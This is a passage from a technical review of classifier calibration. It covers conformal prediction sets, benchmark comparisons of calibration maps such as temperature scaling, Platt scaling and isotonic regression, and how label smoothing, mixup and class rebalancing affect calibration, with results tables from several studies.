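The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction held up much better across models than the ECE, because it does not depend on how a model errs. Fillioux and colleagues calculated a new threshold for each of their 17 models, aiming for 90% coverage on ImageNet. The table shows the average number of labels per set for five models, using the three scores described earlier: the simple score (one minus the probability of the class), APS and RAPS. DINOv2-B and VICReg learned from unlabelled images, CLIP and MetaCLIP from images with captions, and the last model from ImageNet's own labels.

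| Model | Accuracy | Simple score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 83.9% | 1.36 | 7.50 | 1.67 |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 72.0% | 3.03 | 9.50 | 3.73 |
| VICReg (ResNet-50x2) | 75.7% | 3.08 | 13.49 | 3.89 |
| MetaCLIP | 75.8% | 2.39 | 9.43 | 2.84 |
| ViT trained on ImageNet labels | 76.1% | 2.36 | 38.75 | 4.46 |

Coverage was between 90.0% and 90.1% for every model and score in the table. The theorem predicts this for new thresholds, so the result is mainly a check of the procedure. The experiment did not test thresholds kept from another model.

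Set size varied much more. MetaCLIP and the ViT trained on labels had nearly the same accuracy and set size with the simple score, but with APS the ViT's sets were four times as large as MetaCLIP's. APS is sensitive to how much probability a model spreads over hundreds of unlikely classes, which accuracy does not measure. A company that replaced MetaCLIP with this ViT would keep its 90% coverage but might find the APS sets too large to use.

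A more accurate model also does not guarantee more even coverage across classes. With the simple score, DINOv2-G, the most accurate of the 17, had an average set size of 1.18, but in its worst class the sets contained the true label for only 24% of the images. With APS, this figure rose to 46% and the average set size to 4.08. The lowest of 1,000 class estimates is partly due to chance, but the difference between the scores fits their design, since APS sets grow when a model is uncertain.

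Improving the model made the sets smaller. Fillioux and colleagues adapted CLIP to 11 datasets with 16 labelled images per class. The average set size with the simple score fell from 5.29 for the original CLIP, which had seen no labelled examples of the tasks, to about 2.1 after adaptation.

### Calibrating first

Fillioux and colleagues found that calibrating the probabilities before building prediction sets from them made APS sets larger for all 17 models. For DINOv2-B, a temperature of 1.1 reduced the ECE from 0.029 to 0.018 but increased the average APS set from 7.50 labels to 10.46. For CLIP, the average grew from 9.50 to 11.11. RAPS sets changed only slightly, some up and some down, and sets from the simple score hardly changed.

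A temperature above 1 moves probability to the many unlikely classes, so APS sets have to include more classes to keep coverage at 90%. With the simple score, the temperature changes the probabilities but largely preserves how cases rank by score, so the new threshold gives nearly the same sets. The larger APS sets slightly improved coverage in the worst class for most models.

Histogram binning had a far larger effect. It removed nearly all of the measured calibration error, but the average set grew from 1.36 labels to 27 for DINOv2-B with the simple score, and from 3 to 148 for CLIP. The sets probably grew because binning gives many classes the same probability, so those classes enter a set together or not at all.

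A user who needs both calibrated probabilities and small sets can avoid the conflict by applying the calibration map only to the probabilities and building the sets from the uncorrected outputs. For an underconfident model such as ConvNeXt, temperature scaling should shrink APS sets, because the model's temperature is below 1. In the tests on CLIP, APS sets grew steadily as the temperature rose from 0.85 to 2.

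### Old thresholds on new kinds of images

Fillioux and colleagues also calibrated three of the models on ordinary ImageNet images and measured coverage on four shifted versions. Two of these were ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The others contain sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons (ImageNet-R). The target was again 90%:

| Test images | DINOv2-B, simple score | CLIP, simple score | VICReg, simple score | DINOv2-B, APS | CLIP, APS | VICReg, APS |
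|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.9% | 87.7% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 88.4% | 87.7% | 82.6% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7% | 89.3% | 76.1% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 64.6% | 64.8% | 53.1% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 87.9% |

On the misleading photographs of ImageNet-A, the probability of the true class often fell below the simple score's fixed cut-off, so its coverage dropped to between 53% and 65%. RAPS did little better, with coverage between 51% and 73%, because its penalty keeps the sets small. The APS sets grew as the models became less certain, averaging 25 labels for DINOv2-B, 39 for CLIP and 60 for VICReg.

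This protection depends on the model becoming less certain when it makes more mistakes, which no theorem guarantees. For CLIP on ImageNet-V2, APS covered fewer images than the simple score did. On ImageNet-A, APS averaged about 90% coverage, but each of the three models had at least one class for which the sets never contained the true label.

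## Large benchmarks of calibration methods on tabular and image data

Calibration maps improve image classifiers much more than they improve models for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or patient records). They often don't improve the best tabular models at all, and some popular methods make those models' probabilities worse.

### 1,791 comparisons with and without a correction

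For *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues collected stored predictions for 1,791 model-dataset pairs. The classical tabular models include logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The newer ones include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which are pretrained on other tables. The image models range from early convolutional networks to the vision transformers that Hekler and colleagues studied.

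For each pair, they fitted up to 19 maps on one set of predictions and used another set to measure how much each map lowered the Brier score. A map's win rate estimates how often it would beat a randomly chosen alternative on a new pair, with the uncorrected outputs included among the alternatives. For classical models on two-class tabular data, the best maps had a win rate of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected outputs. For images with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling had a win rate of nearly 0.95, while the uncorrected outputs were below 0.2.

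The table shows the average fall in the Brier score. A minus sign means that the score got worse.

| Models and task | Pairs | Temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling | Best map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular, two classes | 832 | 0.0024 | 0.0035 | Quadratic scaling, 0.0036 |
| Newer tabular, two classes | 314 | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | Quadratic scaling, 0.0025 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 0.0281 | 0.0282 | Venn-Abers, 0.0348 |
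| Classical tabular, more classes | 520 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | Structured matrix scaling, 0.0063 |
| Newer tabular, more classes | 84 | −0.0002 | 0.0000 | Spline, 0.0003 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | 0.0409 | 0.0406 | Structured matrix scaling, 0.0517 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | 0.0032 | 0.0042 | Ensemble temperature scaling, 0.0042 |

A narrow win raises a method's win rate as much as a wide one. On two-class problems with the newer tabular models, quadratic scaling, beta calibration and splines all had win rates above 0.7. But quadratic scaling lowered the Brier score by only 0.0025 on average, and zero is well inside the 95% confidence interval.

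How the tabular models were selected may explain part of the contrast with images. For most of the tabular data, Berta and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation log loss, which already favours good calibration. For the newer two-class models, they selected on ranking ability instead, which ignores calibration, and the maps had more to correct in those models. On the newer models with more than two classes, 12 of the 17 maps ranked below leaving the predictions uncorrected.

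Flexibility alone did not help. On images with more than two classes, plain matrix scaling raised the Brier score by 0.105, while structured matrix scaling, which adds penalties to the same formula, lowered it by 0.052. Splines fitted to one class at a time beat structured matrix scaling on tabular data with three classes, but fell behind as the number of classes grew. On ImageNet, every method fitted to one class at a time made the models worse, and Berta and colleagues left out matrix scaling because it would have needed about a million fitted parameters.

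### Why binning looks good by ECE

On the classical two-class models, histogram binning with equal numbers of examples in each bin improved the ECE more than any other map but had the worst average Brier score.

With ten bins, the map's outputs are ten observed frequencies, so the ECE measures little more than whether those frequencies recur in new data. Suppose a bin mixes equal numbers of cases with true probabilities of 0.82 and 0.94. The map assigns them all 0.88, and the ECE is zero because that is right on average. But ignoring the difference adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to their Brier score, as much as the best map reduced the score on these models.

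Smooth maps keep such differences. On the classical two-class models, replacing the steps of isotonic regression with the sloping lines of the centred version raised the average gain from 0.0023 to 0.0030. (On the image collections other than ImageNet, the ordinary version was slightly ahead.)

The ECE can miss much larger losses of accuracy. On ImageNet, the same kind of binning improved the ECE by 0.028, nearly as much as temperature scaling did, while accuracy fell by 74 percentage points. The bin sizes probably explain the drop. Each of the 1,000 classes has its own ten bins, and each bin holds a tenth of the images, but only about one image in 1,000 belongs to the class. Even if the top bin contains all of these, they make up just 1% of the images in it. An average image lands in the top bin for about 100 classes, which all get roughly the same probability. Confidence and accuracy are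 then both very low, so the gap between them, which the ECE measures, is small.

Berta and colleagues therefore rank maps by proper scores, which also count any rise in refinement error. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, mention the common objection that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to separate cases. The objection is sound for comparisons between different models, because one may score better through refinement alone, but it has little force when only the map changes, because no map can lower the refinement error.

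Binned calibration measures are also unreliable for comparing models. Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked 21 uncorrected classifiers by a refined variant of the ECE, and the classifier that always predicts the overall frequency ranked first.

Proper scores may still give the wrong ranking for some users. They depend on the calibration of all the class probabilities, so a calibration map that works very well only for the top class could rank too low for someone who needs only that. Berta and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark.

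### Do the two benchmarks disagree about Platt scaling?

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five calibration methods on 21 classifiers, using 30 two-class datasets from TabArena, the collection that also supplied *CalArena*'s newer tabular models. Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of runs. The three strongest models, which included TabICL and the boosted-tree method CatBoost, usually did better without calibration. In *CalArena*, by contrast, Platt scaling was among the three best two-class methods.

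That high rank is for Platt scaling applied to logits. When Berta and colleagues applied the same curve to probabilities, the average improvement in Brier score fell from 0.0025 to 0.0005 on the newer tabular models and from 0.034 to 0.011 on two-class images. On the classical models, its win rate was lower than that of no correction, although it still improved the Brier score slightly on average. This is probably because the curve helps badly calibrated models a lot but cannot leave a well-calibrated one unchanged.

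Manokhin and Grønhaug don't explicitly say which form they used. They describe post-hoc calibration as turning probabilities into probabilities, and they cite the Python library scikit-learn for the curve. Scikit-learn's calibration tool uses a model's raw decision score if there is one and its probabilities otherwise. Models that return only probabilities would get the weaker form whether the paper followed its own description or used scikit-learn's tool.

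With that in mind, the two studies look much alike. The table shows average changes in log loss, where a minus sign is an improvement:

| Method | Manokhin and Grønhaug | Berta and colleagues, classical models | Berta and colleagues, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | −0.016 | −0.013 |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | −0.012 | −0.014 |
| Platt scaling on logits | – | −0.011 | −0.014 |
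| Platt scaling on probabilities | −9.8% (form not stated) | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Isotonic regression | Slight increase | +0.162 | +0.029 |

Results vary so much between datasets that every confidence interval in the last two columns includes zero, and Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests. Still, the methods rank in nearly the same order in both studies. Isotonic regression comes last because it can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The Brier score limits the penalty when these outputs are wrong, and by that measure isotonic regression was better on average than no correction in both studies.

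Corrections other than Platt scaling also harmed CatBoost, and the form of Platt scaling can't explain that. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration examples out of the training data, so every corrected model was trained on fewer examples than the uncorrected model it was compared with. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the smaller training set from the effect of the correction itself. *CalArena* avoids this problem by comparing the same trained model before and after correction.

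The relevant comparison depends on who trains the model. *CalArena* better describes the situation of a company that buys a finished model, because the company cannot add its labels to the training set. A company that trains its own model has less training data if it sets some aside for calibration, and the results of Manokhin and Grønhaug include the effect of that loss.

They recommend beta calibration or Venn-Abers as a starting point. Venn-Abers had fewer very bad results, but it increased prediction time by an average of 140%, while beta calibration hardly changed it. Refitting also takes a lot of computation for tabular foundation models, which do most of their processing at prediction time and have to process the whole calibration set.

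### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression under four conditions

Averaging results across conditions can hide a calibration method's failure in some of them. Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression under four altered versions of one dataset, and specified the hypotheses before the analysis was final. Temperature scaling lowered the Brier score in all four conditions, by between 0.0002 and 0.0074. Isotonic regression lowered it by 0.004 in one condition and raised it by 0.027 to 0.056 in the other three. Virdee had first pooled the conditions and missed this reversal.

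Virdee also measured the calibration slope, which shows how far the true log-odds move when the stated log-odds move by one. A perfect slope is 1, and a lower slope means the stated probabilities are too extreme. Temperature scaling had slopes of 0.76 to 0.95, and isotonic regression had slopes of 0.14 to 0.27. If there is no other error, a stated probability of 0.90 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.84 at a slope of 0.76 and about 0.58 at a slope of 0.14.

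The two methods did not differ significantly in how well they ranked cases. Virdee gives no confidence intervals for the Brier scores and slopes, and the dataset, the model and the nature of the four conditions remain unidentified. The study is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with the log-loss results for isotonic regression.

### Labels that hide disagreement

All of these comparisons treat the recorded label as the truth. If 60 of 100 annotators answer "yes" and 40 answer "no", a dataset that keeps only the majority vote records "yes". A calibration map fitted to many such labels pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, although 0.6 would describe the annotators better.

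*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured the effect with nine combinations of model and data. Three used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small images. The other six used ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full spread of answers, then scored both against the spread of answers on new examples.

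The temperature fitted to single labels was worse in all nine cases. Its Brier score was higher by only 0.002 to 0.003 on images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentences, where the better temperature was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern, so the problem comes more from the labels than from the calibration map.

Label type probably doesn't fully explain the results for the sentences, however. In five of the six language tests, the temperature fitted to the spread of answers also gave a lower ECE against the majority labels. If the labels were the only difference, the temperature fitted to single labels should have given the lower ECE there. ChaosNLI contains deliberately ambiguous examples, while Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on a separate validation set that was presumably easier, so part of the gap may be ordinary distribution shift.

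More flexible calibration maps do not solve the problem. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10H, with test labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers. Choosing a temperature for each image gave an ECE of 4.4%, against 4.3% for a single temperature. A variant called LS-TS, which also needs no extra annotations, reached 1.6%. If collecting several answers per example is affordable, the same answers can also be used to calibrate every later model.

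### A default for a model that does not exist yet

Berta and colleagues refitted every calibration map for each model, as did Manokhin and Grønhaug. Their results can help in choosing which calibration method to refit when a model is replaced, but they are not evidence that a map fitted to the old model will still work on the new one.

Ensemble temperature scaling is a cautious default. It did not worsen the average Brier score in any of *CalArena*'s seven collections and, like temperature scaling, it does not change the predicted class. With two classes, Platt scaling on logits improved the score more than ensemble temperature scaling did on images and newer tabular models, and slightly less on classical tabular models. For image models with up to a few hundred classes, structured matrix scaling is better if there are enough labels. These results are averages, so any of the three methods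 can still harm a particular model.

Any comparison of calibration methods should include the uncorrected outputs. According to scikit-learn's documentation, logistic regression is more likely than most classifiers to be well calibrated without correction, and the benchmarks suggest that many tuned tabular models are too. A user can check by comparing the Brier score or log loss with and without the calibration map on labelled examples not used for fitting.

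Checking whether a calibration map helps takes more labels when the possible gain is small. If a model predicts 0.75 where 0.70 would be right, correcting it lowers the Brier score by 0.0025, about the best average gain on the newer two-class tabular models. A gain of that size needs about 1,300 test cases to reach twice its standard error. If the model predicts 0.90 instead, about 80 cases are enough. A company with a strong tabular model of its own and only a few hundred spare labels therefore can't tell whether a map helps, and may do better to train on those labels and leave the outputs alone.

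## Post-hoc calibration compared with changes to the training data

Changing the training data can make a model more accurate, which temperature scaling cannot do, but its effect on calibration is hard to predict. A change that corrects an overconfident network can make a well-calibrated one badly underconfident. Developers can also change the data to help the model tell cases apart, then correct its probabilities after training.

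### What a model learns from altered labels

Training with log loss pulls a model's output towards the average label of similar examples. If 80 of 100 similar scans show a tumour, the output that minimises the loss for such a scan is 0.8. Changing the labels changes this average, so even a perfectly trained model will output a value that differs from the true frequency.

Label smoothing takes a share ε of each label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. For a class with true probability p, the best output becomes (1 − ε)p + ε/K. With two classes and ε = 0.1, a true probability of 1 becomes 0.95, 0.8 becomes 0.77, and 0.5 stays the same. A perfect learner would therefore be underconfident. Real networks often fit their training labels so closely that they are overconfident on new data, and smoothing can offset this. But the size of the offset depends only on ε and K, not on how overconfident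 the network would have been.

A single temperature cannot reverse smoothing exactly. In the two-class example, T = 0.87 turns 0.77 back into the true probability of 0.8, but turning 0.94 back into 0.99 needs T = 0.60.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. It draws the proportions at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α is an adjustable setting. At α = 1, all proportions are equally likely and the larger share averages 75%. At α = 0.4, the larger share averages 84%, and as α approaches 0, the images hardly mix.

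The blended labels appear to matter more for calibration than the blended images. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) also trained networks on blended images that kept only the label of the image with the larger share. These networks did not show the calibration benefit of full mixup.

A blended label can also be wrong. A mixture of two very different pictures may resemble neither class, or may happen to resemble a third. In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023), Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc prove that the probability of a wrong label has a lower bound that grows with the distance between the two classes. They found that mixing only similar images gave better calibration than also mixing dissimilar ones, so their method blends similar pairs more strongly than distant ones. Luo, Tao and colleagues address the same problem in *Beyond One-Hot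 Labels* (2025) with semantic mixing, which uses an image generator to produce pictures that combine features of two classes.

Ordinary data augmentation, such as flipping or cropping a picture, does not change the label, so it does not push the model's probabilities away from 0 and 1. It does make the training images harder to memorise. AugMix, a stronger form of augmentation, combines several altered copies of the same picture.

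### Rebalancing and its exact correction

Class rebalancing changes how often the model sees each class. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a rare complication and trains on all the patients who had it but only a random fraction b of those who did not. Among patients with the same record, let p be the true share with the complication. Rebalancing keeps all of the p and only b(1 − p) of the rest, so the odds in the training data are

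p ÷ (b(1 − p)) = (1/b) × p/(1 − p).

The odds are 1/b times too high for every patient. With b = 0.1, a patient with a true risk of 9.1% has odds of 0.1, which become 1, so the model reports 50%. To undo this, the hospital multiplies the reported odds by b. If the model reports p′, the corrected risk is

p = bp′ ÷ (bp′ + 1 − p′).

For b = 0.1, a reported probability of 20% becomes 2.4%, 80% becomes 29%, and 90% becomes 47%. The correction adds ln b, here −2.3, to every logit, which is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a known shift. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it leaves a two-class probability of 50% unchanged at any temperature.

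With more than two classes, the user multiplies each class's probability by its frequency where the classifier is used divided by its frequency in training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, applied this formula to brain-scan classifiers. The training images are split almost equally among three tumour types and a no-tumour class, so about 75% show a tumour. For a clinic where 10% of scans show a tumour, the formula divides the odds of a tumour by about 27, which reduces a reported probability of 90% to 25%.

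The correction is exact if the model has learned the rebalanced frequencies perfectly and each class looks the same in training as in use. It fails if the hospital drops patients by a rule related to their records rather than at random. It is also inexact for methods such as SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones and so changes what the rare class looks like.

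Studies of clinical risk models suggest that the distortion from rebalancing often comes with no benefit. In *The Harm of Class Imbalance Corrections for Risk Prediction Models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested random undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression, using simulations and ovarian cancer data. Models trained with each of the three methods strongly overestimated risks, and none ranked patients better than a model trained on the original data. Rebalancing improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms at the usual cut-off, but so did moving the cut-off instead.

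A later simulation study of machine-learning models by Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) also found overestimated risks, which recalibration did not always correct. The formula assumes a perfect learner, so this result doesn't contradict it. If a hospital discards the records of 90% of its patients without complications, it loses most of what the model could have learned about them, and correcting the model's outputs can't recover that information.

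### Mixup on single networks

The results of Thulasidasan and colleagues for an 18-layer ResNet show how much the strength of mixup matters. The mild setting was α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mild mixup | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
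| Strong mixup (α = 1) | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

Every change to the labels improved accuracy, but only mild mixup also improved calibration. Strong mixup made the networks underconfident and quadrupled the ECE on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was almost the same with mild and strong mixup, so a developer who chose α by accuracy alone would miss the difference in calibration.

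Mixup also improved calibration on ImageNet and on three text datasets, where it blended word representations instead of pixels. The benefit lasted when Thulasidasan and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200. But they left temperature scaling out of these comparisons, noting that it generally produces well-calibrated scores. On CIFAR-100, mixup's mild gain still left an ECE of 0.035, while temperature scaling had reduced the ECE of a different ResNet to 0.013 in tests by Guo and colleagues.

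*On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes, 2020) found that mixup made calibration worse on four of five image datasets. The table shows averages over several networks. The bird and car networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy without mixup | Accuracy with mixup | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
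| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 96.0% | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 80.0% | 0.116 | 0.037 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 96.4% | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Birds | 78.5% | 79.6% | 0.024 | 0.142 |
| Cars | 86.7% | 86.7% | 0.021 | 0.181 |

Mixup helped only on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary networks had by far the largest error. This is consistent with mixup lowering confidence whether or not the network is overconfident. Maroñas and colleagues make the same point theoretically. They argue that mixup forces the model's confidence to change linearly between any two images, regardless of how many examples of each class actually lie between them, even though calibration depends on those numbers.

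They attribute the difference from the earlier results to their deeper networks. The strength of mixup may also have contributed. They took α from the original work on mixup where they could, and such earlier work used α = 1 on CIFAR, according to Thulasidasan and colleagues. To correct the underconfidence, they added a term to the training loss that penalises the gap between average confidence and accuracy. With this term, the average ECE of the mixup networks was between 0.016 and 0.050 on all five datasets. They did not measure whether temperature scaling would have removed the underconfidence.

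### Mixup and ensembles

Averaging the predictions of several networks also lowers confidence, so combining it with mixup can lower confidence too much. If one network gives "cat" 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the average is 0.75. If the second network prefers "dog", the average for "cat" falls further. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. An ensemble of well-calibrated networks therefore tends to be underconfident.

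Wen, Jerfel and colleagues measured this with three kinds of ensemble in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2020). The table shows results for BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no mixup | 96.2% | 0.018 | 0.129 |
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 97.0% | 0.064 | 0.093 |
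| CIFAR-10, selective mixup | 96.9% | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-100, no mixup | 81.9% | 0.028 | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-100, selective mixup | 83.0% | 0.023 | 0.089 |

Mixup more than tripled the ensembles' ECE on ordinary images but lowered it on corrupted ones, where the ensembles without mixup were very overconfident. Part of that improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose from 54.1% to 59.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The rest probably came from lower confidence that happened to suit harder data, as with the underconfident image networks that Hekler and colleagues tested.

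Strong label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles, while AugMix, which leaves labels unchanged, mostly did not. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four separate networks had an ECE of 0.006 with AugMix, 0.008 without it and 0.062 with mixup. But on CIFAR-100, the same kind of ensemble had an ECE of 0.051 with AugMix and 0.021 without it, so leaving labels unchanged does not guarantee good calibration.

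Selective mixup, which Wen and colleagues call CAMixup, uses labelled validation images to decide which classes to blend. After each pass through the training data, it compares the model's confidence with its accuracy for each class, then applies mixup in the next pass only to the classes on which the model was overconfident. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The method uses the same information as post-hoc calibration, but has to use it throughout every new training run. It worked less well for ensembles of fully separate networks, whose ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.019, better than with ordinary mixup but worse than with no mixup.

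Rahaman and Thiery found the same underconfidence at about the same time and proposed correcting it with temperature scaling. When Wen and colleagues added temperature scaling to selective mixup, calibration improved further on ordinary images but not on corrupted ones.

### Rankings after temperature scaling

Most of these comparisons measure a model's calibration right after training. If the user will fit a temperature anyway, the relevant comparison is between the corrected models, which may rank differently. Bouniot and colleagues cite earlier work that found such changes in ranking, and Tao and colleagues saw them with different network designs.

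In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Deng-Bao Wang, Lei Feng and Min-Ling Zhang tested how training methods that discourage confidence affect post-hoc calibration. The resulting models were better calibrated than ordinary ones before correction, but they were harder to improve further with post-hoc methods such as temperature scaling and histogram binning. An ordinary, overconfident model could therefore end up better calibrated after correction. This is probably because softened labels push easy and hard training examples towards similar outputs, which post-hoc correction cannot undo.

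Bouniot and colleagues report that a later study by Wang and others (2023) found a similar problem with mixup: models trained with it can become less well calibrated after temperature scaling. To fix this, Wang and others generated two sets of blended images and worked out the correct labels for them, instead of training directly on blended labels.

The best way to test a change to the training data is therefore to apply the same post-hoc correction to the models trained with and without the change, then compare their proper scores. A lower score for the model trained on the new data means the change improved it in a way the correction could not. If the change lowers only the uncorrected ECE, temperature scaling might have done the same in less than a second.

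### Label-smoothed models on harder scans

Asare's brain-scan study shows how label smoothing and temperature scaling can work badly together when the data change. All nine training runs used four classes and label smoothing with ε = 0.1. Asare then fitted a temperature to each model on 1,093 validation images. The models were underconfident on these images, so the fitted temperatures, all between 0.58 and 0.68, raised their confidence.

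Label smoothing alone could have produced such temperatures. Suppose a model learns the smoothed labels perfectly and the true probability of the correct class is 0.99. The model then outputs 0.916 for that class and 0.028 for each of the others, and a temperature of 0.61 restores the 0.99. But every model in the study was trained with smoothing, so the results don't show how much of the underconfidence came from the labels and how much from the networks or their pretraining.

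On the 1,600 test images, the correction lowered the ECE in eight of the nine runs and raised the log loss in all nine:

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.64 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.63 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.59 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.245 | 0.276 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.58 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.228 | 0.262 |

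The test images came from a different mix of sources and were harder to classify. The models misclassified between 4% and 6% of them, compared with at most 1.7% of the validation images. Log loss is especially high for confident mistakes. With two classes, for example, setting T = 0.6 raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.975. This reduces the loss by 0.08 if the prediction is right but increases it by 1.38 if the prediction is wrong. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if fewer than about 5.5% of such predictions are wrong.

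Even the 4% to 6% is probably too low for new patients. Asare found that 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training folder. The six main models misclassified between 8% and 10% of the test images that had no near-duplicate in that folder and shared no known patient with it.

Asare also applied the same temperatures to 1,675 images from another dataset, after removing those that duplicated the original collection. The ECE ranged from 0.031 for ViT-L/16 to 0.205 for MedSigLIP-448, a model pretrained on medical images, whose accuracy fell from 95% to 78%. Without the uncorrected figures for these images, it is unclear how much of the error the temperatures caused. But a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it must have worsened the calibration of any model that was already overconfident on these images.

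### A proof that temperature scaling can fail

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that when some classes overlap, networks trained until they fit every training label with high confidence have calibration errors that no temperature can fix.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a classifier has 100 classes and that two of them, huskies and wolves, look exactly alike, so the correct forecast for such a picture is half husky and half wolf. A network that has memorised its training labels gives a picture that resembles a training "husky" a high logit for husky and about equally low logits for the other 99 classes. After temperature scaling, let q be the probability of husky. Each other class then gets (1 − q)/99, and the average log loss is

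−½ ln q − ½ ln((1 − q)/99).

The loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the correct forecast. At that point "wolf" gets a probability of 0.5%, the same as "teapot". For k classes the gap in loss is ½ ln(k − 1), which is 2.3 for 100 classes and 3.5 for 1,000. Changing the temperature can reduce the model's confidence in "husky", but it cannot move the freed probability to "wolf" in particular.

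The full theorem allows partial overlaps and inputs with any number of dimensions. Even with the best temperature, chosen using the true probabilities, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the amount of overlap times the logarithm of the number of classes. Chidambaram and Ge describe this as asymptotically no better than random guessing because the error of a uniform guess grows at the same rate, though the two errors need not be equal. In the husky example, a uniform guess would have a loss of 4.61.

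The result depends on two properties of the network. Its logits must change little in a small neighbourhood around most training points, and the logits of all the wrong classes must stay within a fixed distance of each other. To support the assumption of high confidence, Chidambaram and Ge measured the logits of a trained network on its training images. On CIFAR-100 the highest logit averaged 18.6 and the second highest 5.5. They do not report the crucial figure, which is how far the second was above the rest. If a real network gives "wolf" a clearly higher logit than "teapot", a temperature above 1 will shift more probability to "wolf" than to "teapot".

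They also prove that a form of mixup can avoid the problem. If the training images near an ambiguous picture include both huskies and wolves, blends of them carry both labels, so the model learns to give both classes a substantial probability. The remaining error then stays below a constant, regardless of how many classes there are or how much they overlap. The constant may be large, so the theorem does not guarantee good calibration.

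The proof also requires stronger conditions than the negative result. Classes that do not overlap must be far apart, and the blends must cover nearly all of the region where new inputs can fall. For inputs with d dimensions, the method blends d + 1 examples at a time, or 3,073 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending pairs is enough for real networks.

### What the accompanying experiments show

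Chidambaram and Ge tested ordinary mixup on images by pairing up the classes and switching 0%, 25% or 50% of the training labels in each pair. Mixup alone had a lower log loss than ordinary training with temperature scaling in all nine combinations of dataset and noise level. On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels switched, the log loss was 1.77 for mixup and 5.95 for temperature scaling. Mixup also had the lower ECE in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was SVHN without added noise, where the ECE was 0.092 for mixup and 0.070 for temperature scaling.

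These figures are weak evidence against temperature scaling, because the temperatures were far from the best. An infinite temperature gives every class the same probability, which on CIFAR-10 means a log loss of ln 10, or 2.30. A well-chosen temperature can't do worse than that on the test data, yet the corrected model's log loss was 5.95. In an artificial test with two classes, its log loss was as high as 4.30, while equal probabilities would have given 0.69.

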